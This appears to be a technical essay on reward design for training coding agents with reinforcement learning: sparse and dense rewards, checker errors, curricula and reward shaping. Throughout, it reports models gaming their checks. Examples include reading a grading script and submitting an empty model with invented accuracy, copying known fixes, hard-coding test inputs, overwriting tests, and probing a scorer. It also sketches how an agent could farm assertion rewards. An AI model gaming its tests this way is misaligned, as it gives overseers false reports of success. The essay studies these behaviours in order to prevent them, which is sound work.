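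Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because none of the models they classed as trained without such rewards took any. That comparison is weak evidence, since they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which trained this way for longer than its predecessor, took 13.

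Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the checker. For the copy rewarded by the original checker, the score on the renamed tasks rose with the reward until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score stalled, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The other copy earned its reward on the renamed tasks, and no gap appeared. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model size, but it shows that the choice of checker was enough to produce the shortcut.

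The export suite could have the same weakness. If the hidden tests use the sample users already stored in the repository, the agent can pass by saving a finished spreadsheet for each of them. The checks would run correctly, but real users would get no spreadsheet.

### The end result is closer to the goal than a single step

This argument concerns what the designer chooses to measure. Neither sparsity nor verifiability guarantees it, as the reward for well-formed tool calls shows.

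A reward that is close to the goal can still lead an agent away from it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. In other words, changing from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

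In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy reward is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because skipping a rewarded room loses the owner 1, and cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for that loss. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy becomes hackable. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 to the owner, to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, worth 2.

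A language model samples its actions at random, which makes an unhackable proxy much harder to find. For example, the robot that earns proxy rewards for the attic and bedroom might clean a room only some of the time. One policy cleans the attic every time and no other room, so its proxy and true returns are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 per cent of the time, so its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. The proxy now favours the policy that is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all such random policies, a proxy that doesn't rate them all equally is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

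No practical test suite meets that standard. But under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a reward is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, whether or not training would lead to it, so a hackable reward can still be worth using. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw's later definition, under which hacking means ending up worse than a reference policy, is less strict.

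For a coding agent, the more immediate problem is that the end result shows little about how the agent reached it. On the original tasks behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An auditing agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The two findings are compatible, since a model may look up an answer that it could have worked out.

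When training tasks come from old repairs with published answers, an agent can earn its rewards by finding those answers. Looking up a fix can be good programming, but that skill won't help the agent build an export feature nobody has written yet.

Agents can also target the scorer. The evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

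### Fewer rewards leave fewer checks to defend

A sparse reward also means the designer has to trust fewer scores. If the coding agent were rewarded at each of its 100 calls, the designer would have to trust 100 scores per attempt. With a single reward at the end, the designer can focus on protecting one test suite and the files around it.

Strengthening the checks can reduce gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as searching server logs or training a small predictive model. The workspaces followed common practice, which left openings for cheating. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the grading script and saw that it never loaded the trained model. It submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, and the script accepted them. Thaman then restricted access to files, protected the grading code and added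 stricter checks. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 per cent before, 82.8 after).

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, at 13.9 per cent, although DeepSeek had trained it on rule-based rewards partly to avoid reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. All of their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

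A single final check doesn't limit the number of ways to pass it. An agent with 100 tool calls can read, edit and run far more than an agent with five, and any of these actions might lead to a false pass. Thaman tested models on harder versions of the same tasks, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. The opportunities for cheating stayed the same, but the median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models, including the five here, cheated more often on the harder versions.

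| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Neither Claude model's increase is large enough to be statistically significant on its own, but the important result is that every model moved in the same direction.

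Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the agent could confirm its own work until the fifth step, which was the first that the grader checked against criteria the agent couldn't see. The coding agent has the same problem with the hidden export suite. Hiding the tests prevents it from copying their expected answers, but also from knowing whether honest work will pass.

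Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger projects with SpecBench, whose 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests of individual features, whatever the project's size, but their pass rates on held-out tests that combine features varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Projects under 10,000 lines had gaps of up to 21 points, while some runs on projects over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100 points. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Giving the agents more steps to improve their code didn't reliably close it.

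The failures included a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table instead of compiling. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, even though an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, so ordinary failure probably accounts for part of the gap. The distinction matters less for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce both kinds of code.

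Held-out tests seem less useful for detecting cheating on short tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A judge model detected clear cases very well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

### How many passes are false

Even a very accurate checker can reward mostly false successes if honest ones are rare. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed honestly and *f* the share of failed attempts that the checker wrongly passes. If every honest success passes, the false share of all rewarded attempts is

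f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)].

Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 attempts and succeeds honestly in 1 per cent of them, and the suite passes 1 per cent of failures. The suite then rewards 100 honest successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures, so about half of the rewarded attempts are false. If the agent succeeds honestly half the time, the same suite, with the same error rate, rewards 5,000 honest successes and 50 failures, so about 1 per cent of the rewarded attempts are false.

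| Honest success rate | False share if 1% of failures pass | False share if 5% of failures pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |

The formula requires the rate at which the agent's own failed attempts pass the tests. The audit of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* instead measured the share of tasks on which a deliberate attack worked, which was 23 per cent. An agent's ordinary failures could pass much less often, at least until the agent learns to attack the tests itself.

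A false share of one half doesn't mean that half of what the agent learns is wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with imperfect checkers in terms of a single quantity,

J = (share of correct attempts that pass) − (share of incorrect attempts that pass).

If the errors are random, training improves the policy when J is positive, has no net effect when J is zero and makes the policy worse when J is negative. In the example with 1 per cent honest success, J is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which is close to perfect. An honest solution earns the reward every time, while any particular way of failing earns it about once in a hundred attempts, so over enough attempts training favours the honest solution.

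The type of error still matters when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-generation experiments behind this analysis, a model scored 20.8 when trained with accurate tests. When random test errors reduced J to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false passes.

Errors in a real test suite aren't random, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. A wrong method that always passes gets the same reward as a correct solution, and the agent may find it easier to repeat. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". After this training, the model solved 0.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 85.6 per cent after training with an accurate checker. The model didn't learn to exploit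 another planted error that worked only half the time.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that when a model more often produces errors that the verifier accepts, its average reward can rise even while its performance on the intended task declines. The designer can't detect this failure from the reward alone.

### How a rare trick spreads

A designer might hope that a trick the agent almost never uses will stay rare. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with a small language model of 1 billion parameters. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, asked the model for short pieces of writing and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. The combined reward was

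(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where w is the weight of the hidden part. The word stands in for a trick, and its advantage for research is that nobody has to judge whether the model used it.

In stories about an ancient forest, the model initially used "forgotten" in 7.8 per cent of its responses, and training raised that to half in 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6 per cent and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45. "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, started at 0.16 per cent and had reached 47.7 per cent when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a trick down but doesn't prevent it, and that no level of rarity is safe. The second conclusion applies only to tricks the model sometimes performs, because, as the company says elsewhere, training can only reinforce what the model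 sometimes does. A trick that requires 30 correct tool calls in a row may never occur.

An agent can also learn a way to game its reward before reinforcement learning starts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Khalifa and colleagues trained models in an environment that let them overwrite the test program. Six models first imitated example solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that hadn't imitated these examples, two learned to hack, and their true performance stalled.

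Zhang provides the best evidence that false passes can also stay harmless. He trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems for 400 steps, using five random seeds. He rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and almost half of the false passes were for code that was definitely wrong. But when Zhang scored both versions on new problems with the larger test suite, their results differed by only 0.2 points. The share of false passes was the same early and late in training, and doubling the length of training didn't increase it. He registered the main comparison in advance and found similar results with two other small models.

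These results are consistent with each other if the harm depends on whether one trick works on many tasks. Listing trains by name worked on every task in Helff and colleagues' experiment, so the model could learn it as a general method. The false passes in Zhang's study were mostly different mistakes on different problems. In the largest group he examined, all 55 wrong programs were distinct, so the model had no common trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

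We don't know which case a 100-call coding agent resembles. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checker errors on long agentic tasks, only audits of the checks. The Qwen team's experiment with penalties for shortcuts is close to such a study, but it counted only the shortcuts that its monitor recognised. Long tasks probably offer more general tricks than Zhang's short problems did, because an agent that can edit files and run commands may find a way to interfere with the testing process, and that trick would work on every task.

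The difficulty of the honest task also affects how fast a trick spreads. In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect planted the word "silver" and varied how the model earned the visible reward, which depended on following instructions such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. When the model had to follow every instruction to earn anything, its visible reward stayed near zero, and "silver" appeared in half of its responses by step 38. When the visible reward was the average over seven instructions, so the model could improve gradually, "silver" took until step 77 to become that common. It also spread faster than this when the task was very easy. With only the easiest instruction in force, the model earned the full visible reward from the start, and "silver" appeared in half of its responses by step 47.

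The all-or-nothing version resembles the hidden suite when the coding agent rarely succeeds. Suppose seven of its eight attempts fail and the eighth passes falsely. Under GRPO, the false pass gets an advantage of about +2.65, and every failed attempt gets −0.38, including those that nearly worked. If six of the other seven attempts had passed legitimately, the false pass and each legitimate pass would get only +0.38.

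## Deciding whether the final reward is enough to learn from

Before training starts, the designer can estimate whether the coding agent will pass the hidden suite honestly often enough to learn from it.

Suppose the export feature has 20 necessary subgoals, such as reading the right records, writing a valid file and adding the button. If the agent achieves each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it achieves all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

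1 − (1 − 0.012)⁸ ≈ 0.09.

The other 91 per cent of groups produce no update, because every attempt in them scores 0 and so every advantage is 0.

| Success on each subgoal | Success on the whole task | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 85% | 3.9% | 27% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |

The last column falls in the final row because a group of eight successes produces no update either.

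Small gains on each subgoal multiply, so raising the success rate per subgoal from 80 to 85 per cent more than triples the success rate on the whole task. A training run can therefore look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly. In Clay and colleagues' film quotation task, a 7-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of about 3.5 per cent, made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation. The smaller model that started at 0.5 per cent never learned it reliably from the pass-or-fail reward. In groups of eight attempts, about 25 per cent of groups would contain a success at a starting rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent of groups at a rate of 0.5 per cent.

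Larger groups don't solve the problem. A group of 64 attempts at the export task contains at least one success about 52 per cent of the time, but each success still takes about 87 attempts on average, the same as with groups of eight.

### Measuring the success rate

Multiplying probabilities gives only a rough estimate, which can be too high or too low. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics questions into chains in which each question used the previous answer. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.8 per cent of single questions correctly. Multiplication predicts that it would solve about 69 per cent of two-question chains and 57 per cent of three-question chains, but it solved 35.1 and 20.1 per cent. They attribute the difference to skills that single questions don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

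Multiplying the average success rate across subgoals can also underestimate success on whole tasks when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent achieves 95 per cent of subgoals on half of its tasks and 65 per cent on the other half, the average is still 80 per cent. But the agent completes 36 per cent of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, so its success rate on whole tasks is about 18 per cent.

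A trial run avoids both errors. The designer can have the untrained agent attempt each of 100 tasks eight times, then count the tasks on which some attempts pass and others fail. This count is more informative than the average success rate, because the same average can hide very different results. If the agent solves each task one time in ten, its average is 10 per cent and 57 per cent of the groups of eight attempts would produce an update. If it solves a fifth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 10 per cent, but only about 20 per cent of the groups would produce an update.

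The trial has to be large enough to detect rare successes. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and at that rate more than a fifth of groups would contain a success. The designer should also read the attempts that pass, because when genuine successes are this rare, a test suite that occasionally passes a bad attempt can make half of the passes false.

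### How the learning signal falls with task length

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly the training signal weakens as tasks get longer. It measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of updates across attempts. When the ratio is low, it takes many attempts to determine which way to change the weights.

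Let a task have *n* subgoals, each of which the agent reaches with probability *p* once it has reached the ones that subgoal depends on. With only a final reward, the average update is proportional to the success rate, pⁿ. Its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that rate, as is usual for rare events. The ratio is therefore proportional to

pⁿ / √(pⁿ) = pⁿᐟ².

Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by √N, so the number of attempts needed to reach a given ratio grows as 1/pⁿ. With p = 0.8, going from 20 subgoals to 40 requires about 87 times as many attempts.

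Fu and colleagues compare this with two rewards that give partial credit. One scores the whole attempt by the share of subgoals reached, and the other gives credit at the turn where the agent reaches each subgoal. The table shows how each ratio changes with *n*, leaving out constant factors.

| Reward | Subgoals that don't depend on each other | Subgoals in a strict sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | pⁿᐟ² | pⁿᐟ² |
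| Share of subgoals, given to the whole attempt | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Each subgoal, given at its own turn | √n | Constant |

Branching tasks, where many subgoals depend on one early step, are less favourable to giving credit at each turn. Under certain conditions, the ratio still falls no faster than 1/log n.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the agent has one turn for each subgoal and always spends it on that subgoal, every subgoal has the same probability, and turns are independent except through the dependencies between subgoals. A coding agent might instead spend 60 calls on one subgoal and then break it while working on another. The calculation also uses the raw reward, whereas GRPO first subtracts the group's average. For subgoals that don't depend on each other, subtracting the average would keep the ratio in the second row roughly constant, but the final reward's ratio would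 still fall exponentially.

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and on a sequence of matrix operations in which each started from the previous result. In both, models trained with partial credit learned faster than those trained with the final reward alone, and the advantage grew with the number of steps. As predicted, the advantage grew more slowly for the matrix operations.

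These tasks have subgoals that a program can check. For less structured problems, the researchers used progressive point matching, in which a language model lists the intermediate results in a reference solution and a judge model checks which of them the agent reached. An agent that reaches the final answer earns full credit even if it took a different route and skipped some of the listed results. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward are also the best under the final reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer with probability 1.

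They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on generated mathematics problems of three lengths. The partial-credit rewards in this table include the final reward as well.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit for each quarter of the attempt | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

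At eight steps the final reward was enough, and crediting each quarter separately was slightly worse. At 16 steps partial credit made a large difference even when it applied to the whole attempt, and at 24 steps only the earlier credit helped. More frequent rewards weren't always better. Rewarding steps that a judge considered logically consistent did worse than the final reward at every length.

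Rare successes may not fully explain why the final reward failed at 24 steps. The researchers sampled 16 attempts per problem, so at the starting success rate of 5.6 per cent, about 60 per cent of these groups would contain at least one success if all the problems were equally hard. Some of the early successes may have been lucky guesses, or most may have come from a few easy problems. A trial run would show whether a few problems produced most of the successes, but the designer would have to read the attempts to find lucky guesses.

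The final reward was still necessary. Without it, the model trained on credit for each quarter scored 6.3 per cent at 24 steps, barely better than before training, compared with 19.1 per cent when the final reward was included. Fu and colleagues say the final reward helps the model learn to format its answer and give it within the length limit.

They also tried competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. Averaged over the training run, only about 0.2 per cent of attempts were usable for training with the final reward, compared with about 95 per cent with progressive point matching. When the researchers later let the models reason at greater length, the final-reward model solved 0.4 per cent of the problems, the same as before training, and the model trained with progressive point matching solved 3.5 per cent. Progressive point matching made much less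 difference on a more ordinary set of problems, where the untrained model already solved 15.6 per cent of the training problems. The model trained with it scored 45.9 per cent on held-out problems, against 44.1 for the final-reward model, and did slightly worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (53.5 against 56.0).

### Making the task easier first

Motwani and colleagues kept the final reward but changed the tasks. They trained their model on single questions for 200 steps, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the last answer in each chain. Each stage helped the model learn more from the next. Training on chains of up to three raised success on chains of four from 6.7 to 15.6 per cent, before the model had trained on any chain that long. With groups of eight attempts, this would raise the share of groups containing at least one success from about 43 to 74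 per cent.

| Training with the final reward | Chains of 2 | Chains of 4 | Chains of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 37.1% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 43.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 12.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 58.5% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The four training methods used equal computing power. The gains also carried over to harder mathematics. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary training on single questions.

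The paper claims that gradually lengthening the task reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the task's length. If the designer trains at full length H from the start, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows as α⁻ᴴ, where α is between 0 and 1. If the designer adds one step at a time and waits until the agent has mastered it, the number grows only in proportion to H, about the same as with a reward for every step. The paper's analysis of the final reward agrees with that of Fu and colleagues, although it defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the square of theirs.

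Mastery is a demanding condition. To complete 36 per cent of 20-step tasks, the agent has to succeed at each new step about 95 per cent of the time before the designer adds another. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and that it learns a separate skill for each length, stored in separate weights. The experiment didn't meet the mastery condition. Motwani and colleagues lengthened the chains on a fixed schedule, and the final model still failed 41 per cent of chains of two. Their results show that gradual lengthening helped this model, but the experiment didn't test how the amount of training needed grows with length.

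The collapse after mixed training is odd, because a fifth of the mixture was single questions, most of which the model could already answer, so it had successes to learn from. One unstable training run could have caused the collapse. Wu and colleagues found that mixing helped when they trained agents to plan trips. Training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests led to 49.9 per cent success, compared with 45.3 for easy requests alone, 41.1 for medium and 25.9 for hard.

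For the export task, the designer could take a repository that already has the feature and remove part of it. If 15 of the 20 subgoals are already complete and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of achieving each of the other five, it succeeds in 33 per cent of attempts, and 96 per cent of groups contain a success. With 10 subgoals left, the figures are 11 and 60 per cent. The hidden suite stays the same, so the designer doesn't need a new proxy.

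This approach requires easier versions of the task that teach the same skills. These are simple to make when tasks are chains of questions, but harder to make when the difficult part is deciding what the subgoals are. Full-length tasks may also be expensive to collect. Motwani and colleagues found that they could use fewer long examples and more short ones with little loss of accuracy, but they had to train for longer.

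### Giving partial credit at the end

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of graded and pass-or-fail rewards for agents that use tools. Their agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel service with six search tools. A successful plan had to satisfy every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every hard constraint, such as the budget. The researchers compared four rewards:

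- **Sum** added up all the partial scores, including the share of rules and constraints that the plan met.
- **Macro** gave credit for meeting all the commonsense rules, for meeting all the hard constraints, and for meeting both.
- **Success** gave 1 for a completely successful plan and 0 for anything else.
- **Curriculum** used Sum for the first two passes through the training tasks, Macro for the next two and Success for the last.

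They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 requests. Each model had first imitated 1,198 of a stronger model's successful attempts, which averaged about nine tool calls. The first table gives the success rate on 1,000 test requests.

| Travel planning | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Sum | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
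| Macro | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The second gives average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the agents answered by searching Wikipedia. The reinforcement learning did not use any of these questions.

| Factual questions | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
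| Sum | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Macro | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Success | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Curriculum | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The differences between rewards are too small to support all of Wu and colleagues' conclusions, which are that small models need Curriculum, that the largest does better with Sum, and that a reward for success alone (Success) is never the best choice. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 percentage points between two equally good models. Success scored below the best reward by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 1.9 at 7 billion. Randomness in training adds further uncertainty, and the researchers give only one score for each combination of reward and model size, with no range across repeated runs. Even if all four rewards were equally good, any given one would come first at none of the three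 sizes about 42 per cent of the time.

The 5.8-point gap between Sum and Curriculum for the largest model is less likely to come from the choice of test requests, though a second training run could still change it. For the smallest model, the training algorithm made more difference than the reward. Two alternatives to standard GRPO raised its success rate with Macro from 30.1 to about 37 per cent, but neither helped the largest model.

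Wu and colleagues attribute the largest model's fall from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent on the factual questions to an overly dense reward that made it too specialised in travel planning. Accuracy fell on all seven question sets, although one small set accounts for nearly half of the average drop. But the largest model also scored 3.2 points below its starting point after training on Success, the least dense reward, and Sum improved the two smaller models. A designer should therefore test the agent on other tasks whichever reward it trained on.

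All four rewards come at the end, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of reward timing. It also started from favourable conditions. After imitation training, the models solved between 6.9 and 19.7 per cent of test requests. At those rates, 44 to 83 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success, so it's unsurprising that the pass-or-fail reward worked.

The poor result from training only on hard requests is a better warning. The researchers blame the rarity of successful plans. They used Curriculum for that run, so the model received partial credit for four of its five passes through the data, but this didn't make up for the tasks being too hard.

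### A decision rule

There is no established threshold for how many groups need to contain both successes and failures. These studies mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of their tasks were much shorter than 100 tool calls. For a first attempt, the designer could treat a quarter of groups as enough and a twentieth as too few, and consider the options in this order:

1. **Keep the final reward alone** if at least a quarter of groups are mixed and the successes are genuine. The designer should then check that success on full tasks starts to rise, allowing for a plateau like the 40 steps that Clay and colleagues saw.
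2. **Make the tasks easier first** if too few groups are mixed and easier versions exist. This comes before any change to the reward because the agent still earns nothing except by passing the full suite.
3. **Add partial credit at the end** if easier versions don't exist or progress stops when the tasks get longer. The count of passed assertions is a natural choice, provided that failed attempts get different counts. If all eight attempts pass the same 12 assertions, the count gives no more information than a zero.
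4. **Add rewards along the way** if counts differ but success on full tasks still doesn't improve, as happened at 24 steps in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. The designer should keep the final reward as well. This option comes last because it requires the designer to trust many more scores. A method that spreads the final reward over the steps is an alternative that needs no new checks, but it can't help when every attempt fails.

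In the export example, only 9 per cent of groups contain a success, so the designer would start with repositories in which most of the feature already works. If the agent learns to complete the last ten subgoals but makes no progress when 15 remain, the designer would next reward the number of assertions passed. If the agent then regularly passes 14 of the 20 assertions but never all 20, the designer would look for rewards that identify the steps that lead to passing the other six.

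## Designing small rewards that do not replace the goal

An agent that rarely earns the final reward can learn from smaller ones along the way, unless it learns to collect them without finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. OpenAI reported a similar result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, its agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

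Both agents were farming their rewards. The coding agent could do the same if it earned 0.05 each time a hidden assertion started to pass, by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same one. Fifty repairs would earn 2.5, compared with 1 for passing the full suite.

### Rewarding changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add small rewards without creating this incentive. The designer gives every state *s* a progress score Φ(s), called its potential. For the coding agent, the potential could be the share of assertions that currently pass. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent earns

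γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its usual reward, where γ is the discount factor. Progress therefore earns a reward, and undoing that progress costs about the same amount.

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They therefore change every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

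Suppose 12 of the 20 assertions pass, and the agent breaks one in one call and repairs it in the next. Without discounting, it loses 0.05 and then earns 0.05. With γ = 0.99, it loses 0.0555 and then earns 0.044, a net loss of about 0.012 after discounting. The agent recovers this loss at the end of the episode, because the final deduction for its accumulated progress comes two calls later and is discounted slightly more.

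The guarantee requires the designer to use the same γ for the extra rewards as for the rest of training. The potential must depend only on the state (which can include the history so far) and must be zero however the episode ends. Suppose the training program sets the potential to zero when the agent submits its work, but not when the agent runs out of calls. An agent with 12 passing assertions would then lose 0.60 by submitting and could avoid the loss by wasting its remaining calls.

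Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra reward doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy for some environment and final reward. A designer who knows the environment well may still get good results from other forms. The guarantee also doesn't correct flaws in the final reward. If the hidden suite accepts a fake export, faking it may still be the best policy.

### When the extra rewards cancel out

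Without discounting, this method adds the same total reward to every attempt at a task, which is awkward for training language models. Suppose two attempts at the export task fail, one with 15 assertions passing at the end and the other with 3. The first earns 0.75 for its progress and loses 0.75 at the end, while the second earns 0.15 and loses 0.15. Both totals are zero, as is the total for every other attempt, because all of them start from the same repository.

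Standard GRPO compares only these totals, so the agent learns nothing from the extra rewards. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about groups in which every attempt fails, where setting the final potential to zero makes those attempts' rewards identical again.

The extra rewards can help only if the training method gives credit by step. They still don't help if it credits each call with all the rewards after it. From a state where 12 assertions pass, the later extra rewards add up to −0.60 whatever the agent does next, so they can't distinguish a good call from a bad one. The method has to count rewards over fewer calls, such as only the change caused by the call itself, or the rewards from a few calls plus a critic's estimate of the rest.

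Rewarding each call only for the immediate change in passing assertions makes training short-sighted. If the agent needs to restructure the file-writing code, one call may break six assertions before later calls make all 20 pass. This reward penalises the call that broke them, and the guarantee about the best policy no longer applies.

A designer who wants to keep standard GRPO can leave the final potential in place. Without discounting, the shaping rewards then add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the progress the agent has made by the end. Failed attempts that make different amounts of progress get different rewards, but this changes the goal, because the agent is also rewarded for unfinished work.

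### Milestones and assertion counts

A simpler way to stop farming is to reward each milestone only once. Suppose the coding agent gets 12 assertions to pass at call 40, breaks six of them at call 60, repairs three at call 80 and finishes with nine passing. The table shows what it would earn under five rules, without discounting.

| Reward | Call 40 | Call 60 | Call 80 | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
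| 0.05 whenever an assertion starts to pass | +0.60 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 the first time an assertion passes | +0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Share of assertions passing at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| Change in the share, final potential kept | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Change in the share, final potential set to zero | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.45 | 0 |

If an assertion earns a reward only the first time it passes, the agent keeps that reward even if it later destroys the work. This matters less for milestones the agent can't undo, such as finding the module that writes files. Milestones can also tie the agent to one way of doing the task. Giving full credit for a correct final result, however the agent reached it, prevents this, as Fu and colleagues did.

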